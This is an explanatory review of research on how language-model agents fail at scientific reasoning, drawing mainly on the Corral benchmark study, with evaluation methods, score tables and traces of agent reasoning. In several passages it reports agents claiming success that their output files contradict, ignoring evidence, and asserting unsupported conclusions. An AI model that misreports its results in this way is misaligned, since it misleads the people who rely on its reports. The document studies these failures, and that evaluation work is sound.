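# How Language-Model Agents Fail at Scientific Reasoning, in Hypothesis-Driven and Workflow Tasks

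## What agents are asked to do in science, and what counts as failure

A scientific agent is a program that uses a large language model to do research over many steps. It might start a simulation, read the output, decide what to try next and eventually submit an answer. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes agents that run chemistry experiments, control telescopes, plan gene-editing work and analyse gene-activity data from single cells. Others attempt a whole project, up to the finished manuscript.

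*TruthInsightBench* (2026) orders tests of these systems by how much of the research process they involve. Exam-style questions involve the least, since they supply no raw data and call for no experiment. Benchmarks in which an agent reproduces a published paper involve more. Autonomous research involves the most, because an agent may form its own claim from data and there is no reference answer. A high exam score shows that a model knows a good deal of science, but it is little evidence of how the model conducts an inquiry, and most of the failures of interest occur during inquiry.

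### The parts of an agent

An agent, in the current sense, is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions and reading their results until it submits an answer. Long before language models, computer scientists used the word more broadly, for any entity that perceives its environment and acts on it. *AI Agents That Matter* points out that even a thermostat fits this traditional definition.

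The base model is the trained language model inside the agent. It only continues text, so it cannot heat a test tube or launch a simulation on its own. The scaffold, or harness in some sources, is the ordinary software around the model that formats prompts, passes the model's requests to tools and keeps the history. Tools are functions that, for example, measure acidity or search a database. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents in eight scientific domains, treats tools as part of the environment rather than the agent, so any two agents it compares use the same tools.

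A run begins when the scaffold gives the base model a task description and a list of tools. The model writes some text, such as a few lines of reasoning followed by a request to measure the pH of a sample. The scaffold extracts the request and executes it, and the environment returns a reading. The scaffold adds the reading to the history, and the model receives the full history and writes its next step. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

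Ríos-García and colleagues define the state at step t as the pair (P, h_t), where P is the task prompt and h_t is the history so far. The model and scaffold jointly select the next action based on that state. Everything the agent has learned about the sample is therefore stored as text in h_t. An early reading is normally still there twenty steps later, though the model may not use it.

In ReAct, a common scaffold, the model writes its reasoning and tool requests in one stream of text, whereas in structured tool calling the requests go through a dedicated channel. The survey by Ren and colleagues covers more elaborate scaffolds, with separate components for planning, memory and verification. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. Evaluators can't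 tell from a poor score alone which of the two is at fault.

A trace is the full record of one run, including the agent's stated reasoning, tool calls and results. Anthropic distinguishes the trace from the outcome using the example of a travel agent. The agent may say at the end of the trace that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A scientific agent can likewise report that its simulation succeeded when the output file shows otherwise.

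### Workflow tasks and hypothesis-driven tasks

In workflow tasks, the procedure is known and the difficulty lies in carrying it out correctly. In one such task from the study by Ríos-García and colleagues, the agent has to compute the rate at which atoms diffuse through molten silica, to within 20% of a reference value. The agent fetches a crystal structure from a public database, converts it to the format that the simulation program reads, looks up a force field (the rules by which the simulated atoms attract and repel each other), runs the simulation and computes the rate from the output. The environment has two versions, called scopes. The first prescribes the simulation protocol, while in the second the agent has to choose the parameters and the heating schedule itself.

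An agent can make errors even when the protocol is fixed. Ríos-García and colleagues give an example in a diagnostic question about a simulation of liquid silicon. The simulated box is periodic, so an atom that leaves through one wall re-enters through the opposite one. If the output file stores only the re-entered positions, no atom seems to travel farther than the width of the box. The measured displacement levels off, and the computed diffusion rate is close to zero, which is far too low for a liquid. The program runs normally and prints no warning, so an agent that reports this rate without comment has made a silent error.

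In a hypothesis-driven task, the agent must infer something hidden by proposing explanations, testing them and revising them. For example, it may have to determine whether a clear solution contains silver ions or lead ions. Adding chloride produces a white solid in both cases, so the agent needs another test. The solid will dissolve in hot water if it is the lead salt and in ammonia if it is the silver salt.

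Suppose the agent proposes silver. This hypothesis predicts that the white solid will not dissolve in hot water. Heating the solid in water is the test, and the observation that it dissolves is the evidence. The agent then has to judge that the evidence contradicts silver and fits lead. Dropping silver in favour of lead is the revision, which Ríos-García and colleagues call an update. They also distinguish commitment, the point at which an agent settles on a hypothesis.

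Much of the skill is in choosing a test that can separate the two hypotheses. Adding more chloride would waste sample, since both predict more white solid. Reading the result also takes care. In ULM's *Experiment 2*, a laboratory exercise from the University of Louisiana Monroe, students confirm lead by adding chromate, which forms a yellow solid with it. Because the chromate solution is itself yellow, only a precipitate counts as evidence of lead. Lead chloride is only about three times as soluble in hot water as in cold, according to a laboratory chapter from the publisher Macmillan. A single rinse can leave some behind, and ULM prescribes a second because the residue would otherwise make it harder to tell whether silver is present. If the white solid turns black in ammonia, the sample contains mercury(I), which an agent thinking only of silver and lead has not considered.

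Sequences of these operations can be sound or faulty. An agent that proposes silver, sees the prediction fail and moves to lead follows a productive pattern, a sequence that matches a recognised practice of good inquiry. A faulty sequence is a reasoning breakdown. For example, an agent might name silver and never test it, or it might show evidence non-uptake by heating the solid, logging that it dissolved and never using that result again. An agent can still reach the right answer after either fault.

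The two types of task overlap. A student who follows the flow chart in the ULM exercise is executing a workflow, even though the identity of the ions is hidden. Ríos-García and colleagues address this by widening their ion task from three to five common ions with distinct chemistry to fifteen or more, some of which react alike, and by limiting the sample volume. A memorised decision tree is then no longer enough. A workflow task can also become hypothesis-driven partway through, for example when an agent notices a diffusion rate of zero in its liquid.

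Computers took on hypothesis-driven tasks long before language models existed. DENDRAL, a Stanford program first prototyped in 1965 (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993, *DENDRAL*), inferred a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum, a record of the masses of the fragments produced when an instrument breaks the molecule apart. The program derived constraints from the spectrum, generated every structure compatible with them, predicted a spectrum for each and discarded the structures whose predictions did not match the measured spectrum. It rejected candidates only on the basis of explicit constraints and rules. *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference* (Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, 1969) describes a switch that let the programmer see which major functions had run and what each had returned. A chemist who doubted the answer could trace why any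 rival had been eliminated. A language-model agent's trace offers less, because it records what the model wrote and did while the computation that produced the words remains largely inaccessible.

### Scoring the answer and scoring the reasoning

Outcome evaluation scores an agent by its final answer or product. In the ion task, the environment compares the submitted list of ions with the true one and returns right or wrong. Suppose two agents receive a sample that contains lead. One sees the white solid and immediately answers "lead". The other tests it with hot water, then ammonia, then chromate, and gives the same answer. Both earn the same score. Over many samples, half silver and half lead, the guesser's score would fall to about 50%, which would distinguish it from the agent that ran the tests. But this works only if guesses are unreliable, and an agent may have better shortcuts than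 a coin toss, such as recalling a published answer.

Process evaluation scores the reasoning and actions that led to the answer. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) shows why this score can differ from one based only on whether the answer is correct. Each prompt in its experiment fit two hidden worlds that the model could not tell apart from the visible information, and the same answer was correct in one world and wrong in the other. Twenty-one runs ended in a confident claim that the visible information did not support. Ten of those claims were warranted by neither the evidence nor the outcome, and eleven were right by accident. A control program that checked whether a claim was supported, without access to whether it was true, then made the models fetch the missing evidence. All ten wrong answers became correct, and the eleven correct answers stayed the same but were now supported. The numbers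 are small, but the design leaves little doubt that the original split was due to luck.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tests whether agents' correct answers depend on the evidence by rerunning benchmark tasks twice, once with evidence withdrawn and once with it changed to favour a different answer. A correct answer to the original task earns credit only if the agent responds to the withdrawal and switches to the answer that the changed evidence supports. Under this rule, the Claude agents' score drops from 95% to 41%. Two agents that had answered every original item correctly scored lowest, and the agent that had been least accurate scored highest. This reversal calls for some caution, because part of the highest-scoring agent's lead came from changing its answer after the withdrawal without mentioning that evidence was missing. When credit also requires that mention,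 every agent scores between 17% and 28%.

An agent can also investigate soundly and still reach the wrong verdict through one local misreading. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which has agents audit medical records, therefore scores the investigation separately and checks what agents report about their methods against the trace. Its "defect-free accuracy" credits a correct verdict only if the agent made no errors from a prohibited list. In *ClawTrack* (2026), a study of general-purpose agents, one run got a perfect task score but a process score of 0.38 after a long series of irrelevant searches. Another run started well but skipped the check of its final output and scored zero. Across runs, the correlation between process quality and success was 0.466, so each measure accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other.

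Success without understanding is the more troubling case for science. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) reports agents that repair a system they cannot correctly explain. If the score depends only on the repair, the wrong explanation goes unnoticed.

Reading thousands of traces is slow, so evaluators often have another language model assign process scores. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) tested whether these scores add information beyond a run's outcome and cost. Scores from four judge models with 4 to 14 billion parameters added nothing detectable, but scores from a 32-billion-parameter model on the same traces did. Withholding all raw tool outputs from the judge barely affected its ability to tell good runs from bad, while revealing the outcome affected it a great deal. A process score from an unnamed or untested judge is therefore weak evidence. It is also disputed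 whether process should count at all when the result is right.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The same agent can solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday, since language models vary from run to run. Two measures capture this. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

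pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on each attempt at a task, its pass@4 (the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds) is 94%, and its pass^4 (the chance that all four succeed) is 6%. In practice, evaluators run n attempts, count the c successes and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures.

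Averages over a whole benchmark are harder to interpret because tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest also succeeds 50% of the time, but its pass@4 and pass^4 are both 50%. Real agents fall between this extreme and an agent with the same success rate on every task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage data analysis, reports a pass@3 of 0.542 and a pass^3 of 0.312 for one agent on a group of 48 tasks. If the agent had the same success rate on every task, that rate would have to be about 23% per attempt to produce the first number and about 68% to produce the second. The agent must therefore have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and almost never on others.

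*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats pass@k as an optimistic bound on what an agent can do and pass^k as a pessimistic one, and criticizes the many publications that report only pass@1, too often from a single run. Pass@k can be very optimistic. Brooker (2026) points out in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* that a twenty-sided die reaches a pass@100 of 99.4% if a pass means rolling one particular face.

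Pass@k is a suitable measure when someone can easily recognise a good attempt, as a programmer can by running tests on four candidate programs. A chemist with four conflicting lists of the ions in an unknown solution cannot tell which, if any, is right without redoing the analysis. Pass^k is therefore usually less misleading for hypothesis-driven work, although an agent that repeats the same lucky shortcut every time will also score well on it.

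## Controlled tests: scores across eight laboratory and simulation domains

In April 2026, Ríos-García and colleagues published the largest controlled comparison of workflow and hypothesis-driven tasks so far. Their test framework, Corral, keeps the environment separate from the agent, so they could swap the base model or the scaffold without changing the scientific tasks.

The study used three base models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Each model ran in two scaffolds, ReAct and structured tool calling. Agents had a limit of 20 to 40 model calls per task and carried nothing over between tasks. The study included more than 25,000 runs in total.

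When a run's history grew too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold cut earlier messages, including tool results, to 100 characters. An agent could therefore lose the details of an early measurement because of the scaffold rather than the base model.

### The eight domains

Three of the domains are hypothesis-driven. In ion identification, the agent works out which metal ions a solution contains by adding reagents, filtering, measuring acidity and running flame tests in a simulated laboratory. The simulator computes each observation from thermodynamic data, so an unusual order of reagents still gives a realistic result. In spectroscopy, the agent determines the structure of an unknown molecule from its spectra and can simulate the spectrum of a candidate structure for comparison. In circuit inference, the agent measures the resistance between pairs of points and reconstructs the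 hidden network of resistors. The circuit tasks need almost no scientific knowledge, so they are useful for testing logic separately from it.

Four domains are workflows. The agent operates a real atomic force microscope, which maps a surface with a fine probe. It runs molecular simulations such as the earlier silica calculation, builds computer models of molecules on catalyst surfaces, and trains a machine-learning model to predict the formation energies of materials.

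Retrosynthesis lies in between. A chemist planning a synthesis starts from the target molecule and works backwards, one reaction at a time, until every remaining ingredient can be bought. The agent has a catalogue of reaction templates and tools for checking each step, so it has no hidden fact to infer, but no fixed procedure leads to a good route either. The hardest targets need up to five steps within a budget of $9,999, and an early choice can make the later steps impossible. Ríos-García and colleagues call this strategic reasoning.

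The hypothesis-driven domains contain 76 distinct tasks, retrosynthesis contains 24, and the four workflow domains together contain 15. Any comparison between the types of task therefore rests on a small sample of workflows.

### How the scores change with scope

The table gives the share of successful runs in four of the eight domains. Tasks at a higher scope are broader or less guided. The agents had five attempts at each task, so each score covers five times as many runs as tasks.

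| Domain and scope | Runs per score | Claude, ReAct | Claude, tool calling | GPT-4o, ReAct | GPT-4o, tool calling | gpt-oss, ReAct | gpt-oss, tool calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ion identification, 1 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Ion identification, 2 | 50 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Ion identification, 3 | 50 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
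| Retrosynthesis, 1 | 40 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| Retrosynthesis, 2 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Retrosynthesis, 3 | 40 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Molecular simulation, 1 | 15 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Molecular simulation, 2 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Force microscopy, 1 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
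| Force microscopy, 2 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Force microscopy, 3 | 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Force microscopy, 4 | 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that agents approach the maximum score in workflow domains, but Claude does so in only some of them. It solved every catalyst-surface task in both scaffolds and every property-prediction task with tool calling. Scores don't approach the maximum on microscope tasks beyond the first scope, and they are well short of it in molecular simulation.

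The gap between the two types also depends heavily on the model. With ReAct, and with every scope weighted equally, GPT-4o averages 0.02 in the hypothesis-driven domains and 0.31 in the workflow domains. Claude's gap is much smaller, with averages of 0.48 and about 0.55, but its workflow average rises to 0.79 without the three harder microscope scopes. Whether the strongest model in the study seems to have particular trouble with hypothesis-driven work therefore depends largely on three microscope tasks with five runs each.

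In ion identification, Claude with ReAct named the correct set of ions in 30 of 50 runs at the first scope, 23 at the second and 14 at the third. This decline may reflect the growing number of possible answers rather than weaker reasoning on harder problems. Scoring is all or nothing, and the list of candidates grows from between three and five ions to fifteen or more. Five candidates allow 31 possible answers (any non-empty combination of ions), and fifteen allow 32,767.

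A rough calculation shows how much the number of candidates could matter. Suppose the agent judges each candidate ion present or absent with the same accuracy q, independently of the others. A score of 0.60 with five candidates implies q⁵ = 0.60, so q is about 0.90. With fifteen candidates, the same accuracy gives q¹⁵ = 0.22, a little below Claude's 0.28. The score could therefore fall this far without the agent becoming worse at judging each ion. The subtask scores, which give credit for individual steps, are consistent with this explanation because they don't fall steadily. For Claude with ReAct, they are 0.52, 0.74 and 0.64 across the three scopes.

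The microscope scores drop faster, from 1.00 to 0.40 and then to zero, although this is a workflow domain. The task description specifies all the scan parameters at the first scope but only the objective at the last, where the agent has to choose the scan areas and derive a mathematical relationship from the results. The higher scopes also remove a tool that optimises the image. Each scope contains only one task, so a low score could be due to an awkward task, though loss of guidance is the natural explanation. After zeros at the second and third scopes, gpt-oss scored 0.40 at the fourth by succeeding in two of five runs, which could be luck or skill.

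In molecular simulation, too, the first scope prescribes the protocol and the second leaves it to the agent. Between the first scope and the second, Claude's score rose from 0.53 to 0.70 with ReAct but fell from 0.80 to 0.60 with tool calling. GPT-4o's score also rose with one method and fell with the other. In spectroscopy, where the second scope adds more complex molecules and more ambiguous evidence, Claude's score with ReAct fell only slightly, from 0.42 to 0.39.

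Neither task type nor loss of guidance therefore fully explains the declines. Corral's scopes change the problem and the guidance together, so separating their effects would require an experiment that varies them independently. For example, an agent could analyse the same ion samples with and without a written separation scheme, and perform the same microscope measurement with and without the scan parameters.

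### From retrieval to validation

Ríos-García and colleagues also divided the tasks into subtasks, which experts sorted into retrieval, execution, reasoning and validation. For example, fetching a crystal structure is retrieval, running a simulation on it is execution, interpreting a spectrum is reasoning, and checking a proposed structure against all the evidence is validation. Most combinations of model and scaffold scored higher in retrieval and execution than in reasoning and validation, where scores also varied more between combinations.

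This gradient is informative because steps within a single domain can fall at different points along it. Some workflow steps require judgement. Hypothesis-driven tasks also involve plenty of routine tool use, so an agent that fails to identify a molecule may still have requested the right spectra.

Some of the gradient may, however, be accumulated error, because later subtasks use the products of earlier ones. In property prediction, the agent retrieves data, prepares it, trains the model and then evaluates it. A mistake in the first step can spoil everything after it, and validation usually comes late.

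### Measuring ability with item response theory

An agent's raw score depends on both its ability and the difficulty of the task. To separate the two, Ríos-García and colleagues gave the three base models a multiple-choice test for each domain, without tools. Knowledge questions tested facts, such as which oxide is white and insoluble in water. Reasoning questions required an inference, often from the kind of observation an agent would encounter in the task. The question about the non-diffusing liquid silicon was one of these. Each domain had 20 to 106 knowledge questions and 20 to 29 reasoning questions.

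They analysed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In the version they used, the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_i(θ_j − b_i)))

Here θ_j is the model's ability, b_i is the question's difficulty, and a_i is the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. When ability is one unit above difficulty, the probability is 73% if a_i is 1 and 95% if a_i is 3. When ability is one unit below, the figures are 27% and 5%. An examiner therefore learns much more from a question with high discrimination when the model's ability is near the question's difficulty.

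The analysis estimated each model's knowledge and reasoning abilities in every domain. Reasoning was weakest in spectroscopy, where Claude and gpt-oss each answered 31% of the questions correctly. GPT-4o answered 14% correctly, no better than guessing among four to six options. All three models scored 95% in molecular simulation.

The estimates of difficulty and discrimination for Corral questions need cautious reading because only three models answered each question. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026), a study of coding agents, cites earlier work warning that even 30 test takers are too few to estimate the properties of individual questions well. The Corral estimates must therefore depend heavily on the assumptions built into the statistical fit.

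### Where the variation in success comes from

In a second stage, Ríos-García and colleagues used the ability estimates to predict how often agents succeeded at the actual tasks. If p is the probability of success, their preferred model has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = intercept + λ·K + ψ·R + scaffold + detail + grain + environment and scope + task

K and R are the knowledge and reasoning abilities from the tests. Their weights, λ and ψ, can differ for each combination of environment and scope. "Detail" is the length of the tool descriptions, which ranged from one sentence to a full manual with examples and known limitations. "Grain" indicates whether the outcome was for a whole task or a subtask. The left side is the log-odds of success, which can take any value and so can be modeled as a sum of separate effects.

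Ríos-García and colleagues then estimated how much each term contributes to the differences that their statistical model explains. Reasoning ability accounts for 41.4%, environment and scope for 30.1%, the scaffold for 1.5% and the detail of the tool descriptions for at most 0.1%. In an appendix, they group knowledge and reasoning together as "model identity", which accounts for 45.2% (90% interval, 41.4% to 48.8%). Across eight versions of the equation, the language model's share ranged from 31% to 46%, while the scaffold, tool descriptions and grain together always accounted for less than 4%.

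The abstract attributes the 41.4% to the base model, whereas the body of the paper attributes it to measured reasoning ability. The abstract's claim would be true if the three models differed for any reason, including how reliably they format a request. The body's claim is that reasoning ability is the cause, and an engineer who believed it would train models to reason better.

The raw scores give reason to doubt the second claim, because some agents differed in ways that the knowledge and reasoning tests did not measure. On the molecular-simulation tests, the three models scored the same on reasoning and nearly the same on knowledge, but as ReAct agents at the first scope they scored 0.53, 0.07 and 0.07. In spectroscopy, gpt-oss matched Claude on the reasoning questions but solved 4% of the first-scope tasks with ReAct, while Claude solved 42%.

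The equation can still fit such results because it is very flexible. For each combination of environment and scope, it has three adjustable numbers (an intercept and two weights) to fit three base models. Prior assumptions constrain these numbers, but a large weight can still turn a small difference in estimated ability into a large difference in success. The ability scores may act mostly as labels for the three models. They also vary between domains for the same model, so part of the 41.4% could reflect the domain instead.

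When each result was predicted from all the others, the equation's predicted success rates per task were very close to the observed ones. This is good evidence that the equation describes Corral. But the other results included the same task and the same three base models, so the check is weak evidence that the equation would hold for a fourth model.

The safer conclusion is that the choice among these three base models mattered far more, on average, than the choice between these two scaffolds.

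### Why the scaffold's share is so small

ReAct and structured tool calling both run a simple loop and keep one history, and neither has a separate planner, a memory system or a second model that reviews the work. They differ mainly in how the base model expresses a request. Because the two scaffolds are so similar, the choice between them tends to explain little of the variance in scores, even though scaffold design in general could matter more. Ríos-García and colleagues acknowledge that their scores bound only what minimal scaffolds achieve. The documentation of LamaLab's *Corral* lists two further scaffolds, one that plans hierarchically and one that reflects on its past actions, but the study tested neither.

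Even for these two scaffolds, some effects are much larger than the 1.5% figure suggests. With gpt-oss as the base model, ReAct solved none of the catalyst-surface tasks and tool calling solved all of them. ReAct scored 0.00 and tool calling 0.80 in property prediction, and 0.05 and 0.78 respectively in the easiest retrosynthesis tasks. Claude, by contrast, did better with ReAct in spectroscopy and at the second scope of ion identification. None of the equation's eight versions lets the scaffold effect depend on the base model, so opposite effects partly cancel, and a scaffold that works very badly with one of three models can look harmless overall.

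Formatting errors probably explain much of gpt-oss's poor performance. At least one response was malformed in 41% of its traces, compared with 6.2% for GPT-4o and 0.5% for Claude. Typical errors were invalid syntax in a tool request and, in ReAct, a missing closing tag. The experimenters deliberately added no repair step. A scaffold that caught such errors and asked the model again might have rescued some of the runs. If so, part of the base model's measured weakness could be fixed with a few lines of ordinary code.

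Work on coding agents gives a better idea of how the shares might look with more variety. Bulut's study separated the contributions of models and scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. The full public leaderboard can't be used for this because most models appear in only one scaffold. In the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlap, which cover ten models and ten scaffolds, the model accounts for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. The interval for the scaffold's share is wide, from 2% to 39%. On a second coding benchmark, the shares are 88%, 8% and 4%.

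These percentages leave out differences between tasks, so they are not directly comparable with Corral's. In Corral, the scaffold's share is about 3.5% if we count only reasoning ability and scaffold. The base model matters most in both studies, but the scaffold matters more where the scaffolds are more diverse. A scaffold's effect can also depend on the model. In Bulut, one company's scaffold produced the best result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (53%) and one of the worst for GPT-4o (26%).

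Other comparisons change only the scaffold. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), three models were tested as agents on 15 simulated retail-service tasks in several scaffolds, including the two types Corral uses. All three did worst with ReAct. GPT-4o's success rate was 27 percentage points lower with ReAct than with tool calling, but each task was run only once, so the gap amounts to four tasks.

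Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a larger, preregistered study. Five models answered general-assistant questions in ReAct and in two more structured scaffolds, one that wrote a plan before acting and one that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 points when runs affected by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when they were counted as failures. For GPT-5.5 the gap was 6 points. The ReAct agents also had somewhat different tools, so the ReAct loop itself may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results contradicted Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds.

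In *CORE-Bench Hard*, a scientific benchmark, an agent must install and run the code behind a published paper, then answer questions about the results. Claude Opus 4.5 did far better there in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, than in the benchmark's earlier scaffold, though some corrections to the grading came at the same time. These examples don't contradict Corral's measurement, but they do show that the 1.5% can't be used as a general estimate of what better scaffolds could achieve.

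### Success on every attempt

Ríos-García and colleagues also measured reliability by running each task 15 times, with more randomness in the models' output than in the main tests. In the hypothesis-driven domains, the probability that all k attempts succeed (pass^k) fell below 0.1 by k = 4. These runs were the baseline for an experiment in which agents continued from parts of earlier traces.

The average success rate alone doesn't determine pass^k, which also depends on whether failures are concentrated in a few tasks or spread over all of them. Claude's average was 0.60 in the first scope of ion identification, so its pass^4 could be anywhere from 0.13, if all ten samples were equally hard, to 0.60, if it always solved six and never solved the other four. A laboratory would much prefer an agent of the second kind, because it could learn which samples not to give the agent.

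In the reliability runs, the average pass^4 was below 0.1. A task that an agent always solves has a pass^4 of 1, so the agents could be relied on to solve fewer than one task in ten in these domains.

The result is less dramatic than it sounds, for two reasons. Pass^k can never exceed the ordinary success rate, so an agent that solves 2% of its tasks has a pass^4 of at most 2%, however consistent it is. The earlier traces also came from tasks with success rates between 20% and 80%, because the experiment required both successes and failures. If the baseline curves cover only those tasks, they exclude every task the agents almost always solved, and a steep decline is expected.

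### The age of the models

Developers have since released successors to all three base models. GPT-4o was more than a year and a half old when the study appeared, and in June 2026 Starace was testing Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. No one seems to have published a rerun of Corral with newer models. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* notes that it remains to be seen how reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, perform on this benchmark. Technically, gpt-oss is a reasoning model, but its malformed requests make it a poor representative. Corral's absolute scores are best read as describing only the three systems tested. The way scores change with scope and type of step may well hold for newer models, but only a rerun would show that.

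The nearest substitute is *FrontierChallenge* (Apodex Team, 2026), which tests newer models on scientific workflows that include molecular dynamics, materials characterisation and analytical chemistry. The Apodex Team ran twelve models in three scaffolds and counted a task as passed only if the agent delivered everything the task required. The best combinations of model and scaffold passed 20 of 97 tasks. In analytical chemistry, the average score for partial progress reached 87.6, yet no combination passed more than 4% of the tasks. The newer agents seldom finished a workflow completely, even though the inputs were fixed and the required products were listed.

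## Turning an agent's reasoning into a graph that can be checked

To study the agents' reasoning as well as their scores, Ríos-García and colleagues converted 626 traces into graphs. Each node is a step in the agent's reasoning, such as a hypothesis or a test, and each link is a relation between two steps, such as a result that contradicts a hypothesis. A program can search all the graphs for the same patterns, and a reader can check any finding against the text of the trace. All the traces come from ReAct agents, because these agents write out their reasoning between tool calls.

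### Labelling the steps and drawing the links

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, annotated each trace in two passes. In the first pass, it labelled the steps. A hypothesis is a revisable claim about the system or the answer. A test is any action that seeks new scientific information, and evidence is whatever a tool returns. A judgement interprets a result rather than repeating it. The annotator inferred a commitment when the agent seemed to settle on an answer without full support and refuse to revise it. Two other labels cover routine file operations and the final answer.

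In the second pass the annotator connected the steps, using only six types of link.

| Link | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Hypothesis or judgement | The test that addresses it |
| Observes | Test | The evidence it produces |
| Informs | Evidence or judgement | A judgement, hypothesis or commitment |
| Contradicts | Evidence or judgement | The hypothesis it speaks against |
| Competes with | Hypothesis | A rival hypothesis held at the same time |
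| Updates to | Hypothesis | Its revised version |

In the earlier silver and lead example, the graph links the silver hypothesis to the hot-water test, and the test to its result. The result contradicts the silver hypothesis, and the agent updates its hypothesis to lead.

The annotator had to support every step and link with a word-for-word quotation from the trace. A program then compared these quotations with the original messages. It logged 20,749 mismatches, about 33 per trace, but kept the affected steps and links. A mismatch may be as trivial as a changed symbol in a chemical formula, but the mismatches still make the quotations weaker evidence that the trace supports each step and link.

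### The templates

A template is a small arrangement of steps and links that the program searches for in each graph. Ríos-García and colleagues defined 18 templates. The table lists the eight that matter most here, with five reasoning breakdowns followed by three productive patterns.

| Pattern | What the graph must contain | What must be absent |
|---|---|---|
| Untested claim | A hypothesis | Any link from it to a test |
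| Evidence non-uptake | A piece of evidence | Any later step that it informs |
| Contradiction without repair | A hypothesis that evidence or a judgement contradicts | Any update or alternative |
| Fixed belief | Hypotheses, tests and results | Any update of a hypothesis in the whole trace |
| Premature commitment | A commitment to a hypothesis | An earlier test of that hypothesis |
| Refutation-driven revision | Evidence that leads the agent to replace its hypothesis | – |
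| Convergent evidence from several tests | One hypothesis that several independent tests address | – |
| Evidence-guided test redesign | A judgement that motivates a new test, which yields new evidence | – |

Some of these come from the philosophy and statistics of science. Refutation-driven revision, for example, follows Karl Popper's view that science advances by exposing hypotheses to tests they could fail. Others come from faults the experts noticed while reading traces.

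A pattern isn't always clearly good or bad. In one template, the agent keeps its hypothesis fixed and adjusts the test. Ríos-García and colleagues list this among the productive patterns, but elsewhere describe it as a breakdown, a way of rescuing a failing idea. It could be either. A chemist who repeats a flame test with a cleaner wire to fix a bad measurement would produce the same graph as one who repeats it until the colour fits their belief.

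One instance is enough to mark a whole trace, so the headline finding means that agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of traces, as Science News points out. Some of these lapses may be harmless. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used a similar graph scheme for answers to mathematics, science and debate questions, and found that reasoning models did not use most of their erroneous steps to derive the final answer. An agent can likewise ignore one irrelevant reading in an otherwise sound investigation.

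### Four published traces

Ríos-García and colleagues published an excerpt for each of four breakdowns. The excerpts show what the labels mean in practice, though some fit their labels better than others.

The example of evidence non-uptake comes from spectroscopy. Claude was trying to identify a compound with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂, and a tool returned 20 structures with that formula, including the correct one. Claude wrote that it could see several candidates but did not compare them. It made a side calculation about the formula, said it would focus on the methyl esters in the list, and simulated the spectrum of methyl 9-phenanthrenecarboxylate.

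The agent referred to the list twice but then guessed a structure that wasn't on it. The molecule it simulated has the formula C₁₆H₁₂O₂, so it can't have been one of the 20 listed. Ríos-García and colleagues say the agent never consulted the list, which is a little too strong, but their label is fair in substance.

The untested claim is a weaker case. Claude had a hydrogen NMR spectrum, in which each signal reflects the surroundings of a group of hydrogen atoms. It read one signal as coming from an acetyl group, a methyl group attached to a carbonyl, and then requested a mass spectrum to find the molecular weight. Ríos-García and colleagues object that the agent designed no test for the acetyl group, although it could have simulated the carbon spectrum of a candidate structure. But chemists often collect several spectra before they test any one fragment, and the agent wrote only that the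 signal "suggests" an acetyl group. Moving on to the next spectrum would be a fault only if the agent never came back to the claim.

This example also depends on whether the annotator labels the agent's sentence about the acetyl group a judgement or a hypothesis. The annotator's instructions describe a judgement as an inference from a result, but give "this suggests that X might be the solution" as typical wording for a hypothesis. The sentence fits both descriptions, and it matches the template for an untested claim only if the annotator labels it a hypothesis.

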